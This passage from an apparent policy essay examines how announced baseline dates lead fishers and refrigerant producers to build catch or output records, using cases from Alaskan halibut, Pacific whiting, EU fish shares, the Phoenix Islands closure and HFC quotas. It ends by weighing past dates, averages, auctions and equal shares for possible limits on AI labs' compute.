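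The number of halibut boat owners rose from 2,479 in 1985 to 3,883 in 1990, and the number of sablefish owners rose from 244 in 1985 to 706 in 1988. Pautzke and Oliver watched the process from inside, and their account is good evidence that some of these owners came for the quota, but the figures don't show how many. Many would have come anyway. The halibut catch was worth $37.5 million in 1985 and $86.9 million in 1990, so average revenue per owner rose by nearly half even as the number of owners grew. In sablefish, foreign fleets were leaving and new hooks had doubled what a boat could catch.

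The council's last cut-off survived a court challenge. The government did not issue its final rule until November 1993, and fishers who had started or returned since 1990 sued. They pointed out that somebody who last fished in 1988 could get quota, but somebody who fished only from 1991 to 1993 could not. The law required regulators to take account of "present participation". In *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996), the Ninth Circuit found that the delay "pushed the limits of reasonableness", partly because the government had missed its own deadlines. It upheld the rule anyway, because counting later years would have encouraged the overinvestment that the quotas were supposed to end.

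The delay was longer for Pacific whiting, a relative of cod caught off the American west coast, where quotas based on catches up to 2003 began in 2011. The fishing company Pacific Dawn, which had fished much more in the later years, sued, and in December 2011 a judge ordered the National Marine Fisheries Service to reconsider. The agency kept the original dates, as reported in its *Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery; Trawl Rationalization Program* (2013). A draft assessment by the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2012) listed concern about the control date as one reason for not using more recent years.

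Pacific Dawn sued again and lost, first in 2013 and then on appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *Pacific Dawn LLC v. Pritzker* (2016). The company complained that 34 permits went to companies that had left the fishery in 2003, according to Courthouse News. The judges accepted that the agency could give more weight to its aim of not rewarding companies that expanded after the announcement. EDF (2013), an environmental group that argued for the agency in court, called the 2013 ruling a win for the fishery, saying it protected the integrity of the quota system.

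The whiting date survived more than seven years of waiting and two lawsuits, while Alaska's dates had moved later under much less pressure. In Alaska each plan lapsed or failed before taking effect, so nothing tied the next plan to the old date. The whiting regulators kept one process going from the announcement to the quotas. By 1991 the Alaskan council had also closed a loophole that was open in 1978, because it now had a complete quota system to go with the date.

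### Europe's fixed shares

The European Community divided its fish between countries in January 1983, mainly according to their catches from 1973 to 1978. Ministers added allowances for regions that depended heavily on fishing, such as Ireland and northern Britain, and for fleets that had lost distant fishing grounds when other countries claimed waters out to 200 nautical miles. Each country received a fixed percentage of each stock, and ministers have mostly kept those percentages ever since, under a principle they call relative stability. Countries therefore no longer have an incentive to build up their catch records, because fishing more does not raise their share.

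The shares become more outdated every year. Britain received 9% of the cod quota in the eastern English Channel and France 84%, which became a grievance for British campaigners against EU membership. The percentages changed little until Britain left the EU. The trade deal that followed transferred to Britain, in stages up to 2026, a quarter by value of what EU boats had been catching in British waters.

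Countries outside the arrangement could still build a catch record to support a claim. Mackerel began to feed in Icelandic waters in the mid-2000s. Iceland's catch rose from almost nothing in 2005 to about 112,000 tonnes in 2008, while the EU and Norway, which had long divided most of the stock, accused it of overfishing. The Faroe Islands also raised their catch sharply. In 2014 the EU and Norway agreed to give the Faroes 12.6% of the mackerel, more than double their earlier share, but left Iceland out. Iceland and the Faroes had a fair case for a larger share because the fish had moved, but they also improved their claim by catching first and negotiating afterwards.

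### The Phoenix Islands before the closure

The best-known measurement of fishing in anticipation of a rule concerns a ban on commercial fishing in the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a part of the central Pacific about the size of California. Kiribati, whose waters include the area, closed it to commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used data from Global Fishing Watch, which tracks ships by satellite and infers from their movements when they are fishing.

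McDermott and colleagues compared the Phoenix Islands area with the waters around the Line and Gilbert Islands, Kiribati's other two island groups. Boats there catch mostly the same kinds of tuna under similar rules, but the islands are 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, far enough that boats leaving one area would probably not all move to the other. From January 2012 to August 2013, daily fishing hours per square kilometre followed nearly identical trends in both places. They took 1 September 2013 as the date when people began to expect the closure, because that is when people first searched Google for the area's name together with the word "closure". After that, fishing in the Phoenix Islands rose while fishing in the comparison area stayed about the same. The difference was statistically significant from late 2013 until the ban.

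Fishing increased by 130% relative to the comparison area, and the ban took a year and a half to make up for the extra fishing.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that fishing in the two areas would have kept following parallel trends without the closure, which cannot be tested directly. McDermott and colleagues could not observe fish stocks, fuel costs or what captains expected. They also had no data from before 2012, so they may have missed an earlier rush to fish when Kiribati partially protected the area in 2008. They estimate that similar announcements worldwide would temporarily raise the share of overfished fisheries from 65% to 72%, but this assumes that fishers would respond to every reserve as they did to this one.

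Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues disputed this result, arguing that the surge had nothing to do with the closure and that a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, had increased fishing across several countries' waters and the high seas. El Niño shifts tuna eastward, and the Phoenix Islands lie between the Gilberts and the Line Islands, so fish could have gathered there for a while without raising catches equally on both sides. McDermott and colleagues' result held when they allowed for local sea temperature, but temperature is an imperfect guide to where the tuna were. The closure explains the timing well, because the gap opened soon after people began searching for news of it. I think the study makes a rush likely but leaves its size quite uncertain.

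In a second case, good fishing conditions looked like a rush to fish before a closure. John Lynham's *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* examined a marine monument off the American east coast. Tuna boats appeared inside it between the announcement and the closure in 2016, though none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. But boats just outside the boundary were also fishing more, because conditions across the area were good that autumn.

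### A ban and a quota

Economists would not necessarily expect a fishing rush in open waters before a ban. If boats keep arriving until one more trip earns nothing, announcing a ban gives nobody a reason to make that trip. McDermott and colleagues suggest that the fishery had not reached that point, or that some fleets had an advantage similar to ownership, through access agreements or long experience of the area. Fleets increased their fishing roughly in proportion to how much they had fished there before, which fits the second explanation.

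Fishers who fish harder before a ban want the fish, just as the Chinese companies that bought chips ahead of export controls wanted the chips. When quotas are based on past catches, fishers may also fish harder to earn one. Their aim is then to have a catch on record, and the fish themselves may be incidental.

An owner who expects a ban brings forward only profitable trips, while one who expects a quota based on past catches may also make trips that lose money, as long as the losses don't exceed the value of the quota they earn. Once a ban begins, the stock can start to recover, but extra fishing that earns a quota gives the owner a permanent claim to part of the catch, which the regulator must either honour or buy back.

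The two problems also need different remedies. A past reference date removes the reason to fish for a record, but it does not deter extra fishing before a ban, because a ban gives no credit for earlier catches. Shorter notice helps with both, and McDermott and colleagues recommend spending less time designing reserves.

### Refrigerants in the baseline years

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used in fridges and air conditioners, and many warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016, governments agreed to phase them down through the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. China and most other developing countries would freeze in 2024 at a baseline equal to their average for 2020 to 2022 plus 65% of an older baseline for the gases that HFCs were replacing. They would then cut in steps, reaching 20% of the baseline in 2045. Everyone therefore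 knew the baseline years more than three years ahead. By my calculation, an extra tonne made in one of those years let a country make about 5.5 more tonnes between 2024 and 2044.

China passed the incentive on to companies by dividing its quota largely according to each company's output in the same years. Producers built plants for R-32, an air-conditioning gas, and sold the gas at or below cost for much of the period. The companies, and the stockbrokers who followed them, described the price war as a fight for quota. The 2024 limit for R-32 was about 240,000 tonnes, roughly half of what the plants could make, and the price more than doubled that year.

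This is good evidence that companies chased quota, but it doesn't show how much output they added to get it. Demand for air conditioners was growing, and Chinese manufacturers have overbuilt in industries without quotas. The government also limited the rush by barring new plants for the main HFCs from January 2022, a year before the baseline period ended. India, Pakistan and several Gulf states negotiated later baseline years, 2024 to 2026, so their producers have had until this month to raise output.

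### Past dates, averages, auctions and equal shares

Using a past date is the most direct defence against gaming, but it treats recent entrants worst. One plaintiff in the Alaskan case had fished for halibut in 1975, from 1977 to 1987 and in 1992, and got nothing because the qualifying years were 1988 to 1990. Such complaints become stronger the longer the rule takes, so opponents can weaken a date by delaying. Alaska reduced the unfairness by using landings in 1988–1990 to decide who qualified, and their best five years from 1984 or 1985 onward to decide how much they got. Someone who had long since left received nothing, and a newcomer who had fished in only one year received a fifth of that year's catch.

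Averaging over several years gives a misleading baseline if the years are unusual. Several developing countries complained that the pandemic had depressed their HFC use in 2020 and 2021, and so lowered their baselines. Letting people drop their worst years addresses that complaint but inflates the total, as New Zealand found. For Alaskan crab, regulators averaged each boat's percentage of the catch over the qualifying years, according to the Federal Register. If every boat rushes to catch more, the percentages don't rise overall, but each boat still gains by rushing more than the others.

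If a regulator auctions quota, past catches don't count, so nobody has a reason to build a catch record. Existing owners object to paying for fishing they used to do free, and the richest companies may buy most of the quota. The idea of auctions never got far in Alaska, partly because regulations did not allow them. Russia auctioned fishing quotas from 2001, met strong opposition from its fishing industry and returned to allocating by catch history within three years. Selling is easier when nobody has an established claim. New Zealand gave away quota for fish that people were already catching but sold large amounts of new deep-water quota, which raised about NZ$84 million in four years and more than paid for the buy-back.

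Equal shares also make past catches irrelevant, but an owner can claim more than one share by registering a second boat or splitting a company. If Alaska had divided its annual halibut landings of about 43 million pounds equally among its 5,484 quota recipients, each would have received about 7,800 pounds, too little for a full-time crew and a windfall for somebody who had fished once. Equal shares worked better in British Columbia's fishery for geoduck, a large clam, where each of the 55 licences carries the same share of the catch. The province had stopped issuing licences years before, so nobody could multiply their claims, and the divers' businesses were fairly similar.

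Averaging several years would help least with AI labs, because they grow so fast. If a lab's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, the latest year supplies 72% of a three-year total. Doubling that year's figure raises the lab's average by 72%, compared with 33% for a boat whose catch is steady. A past date suits chip holdings better, since they could be checked against sales records, provided the drafters announce the date before talks begin and a single negotiation adopts it, as with whiting. Newer labs would still object, and Alaska's separation of eligibility from amount would help them only a little. Equal shares suit a limit on the size of one training run, where they amount to a common ceiling. For chips, they would encourage companies to set up subsidiaries unless the drafters had already fixed the list of labs. Auctions would suit chips made after a freeze began, because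 no lab would yet have a claim to them, but a government that earned money from selling permits would have a reason to issue more.
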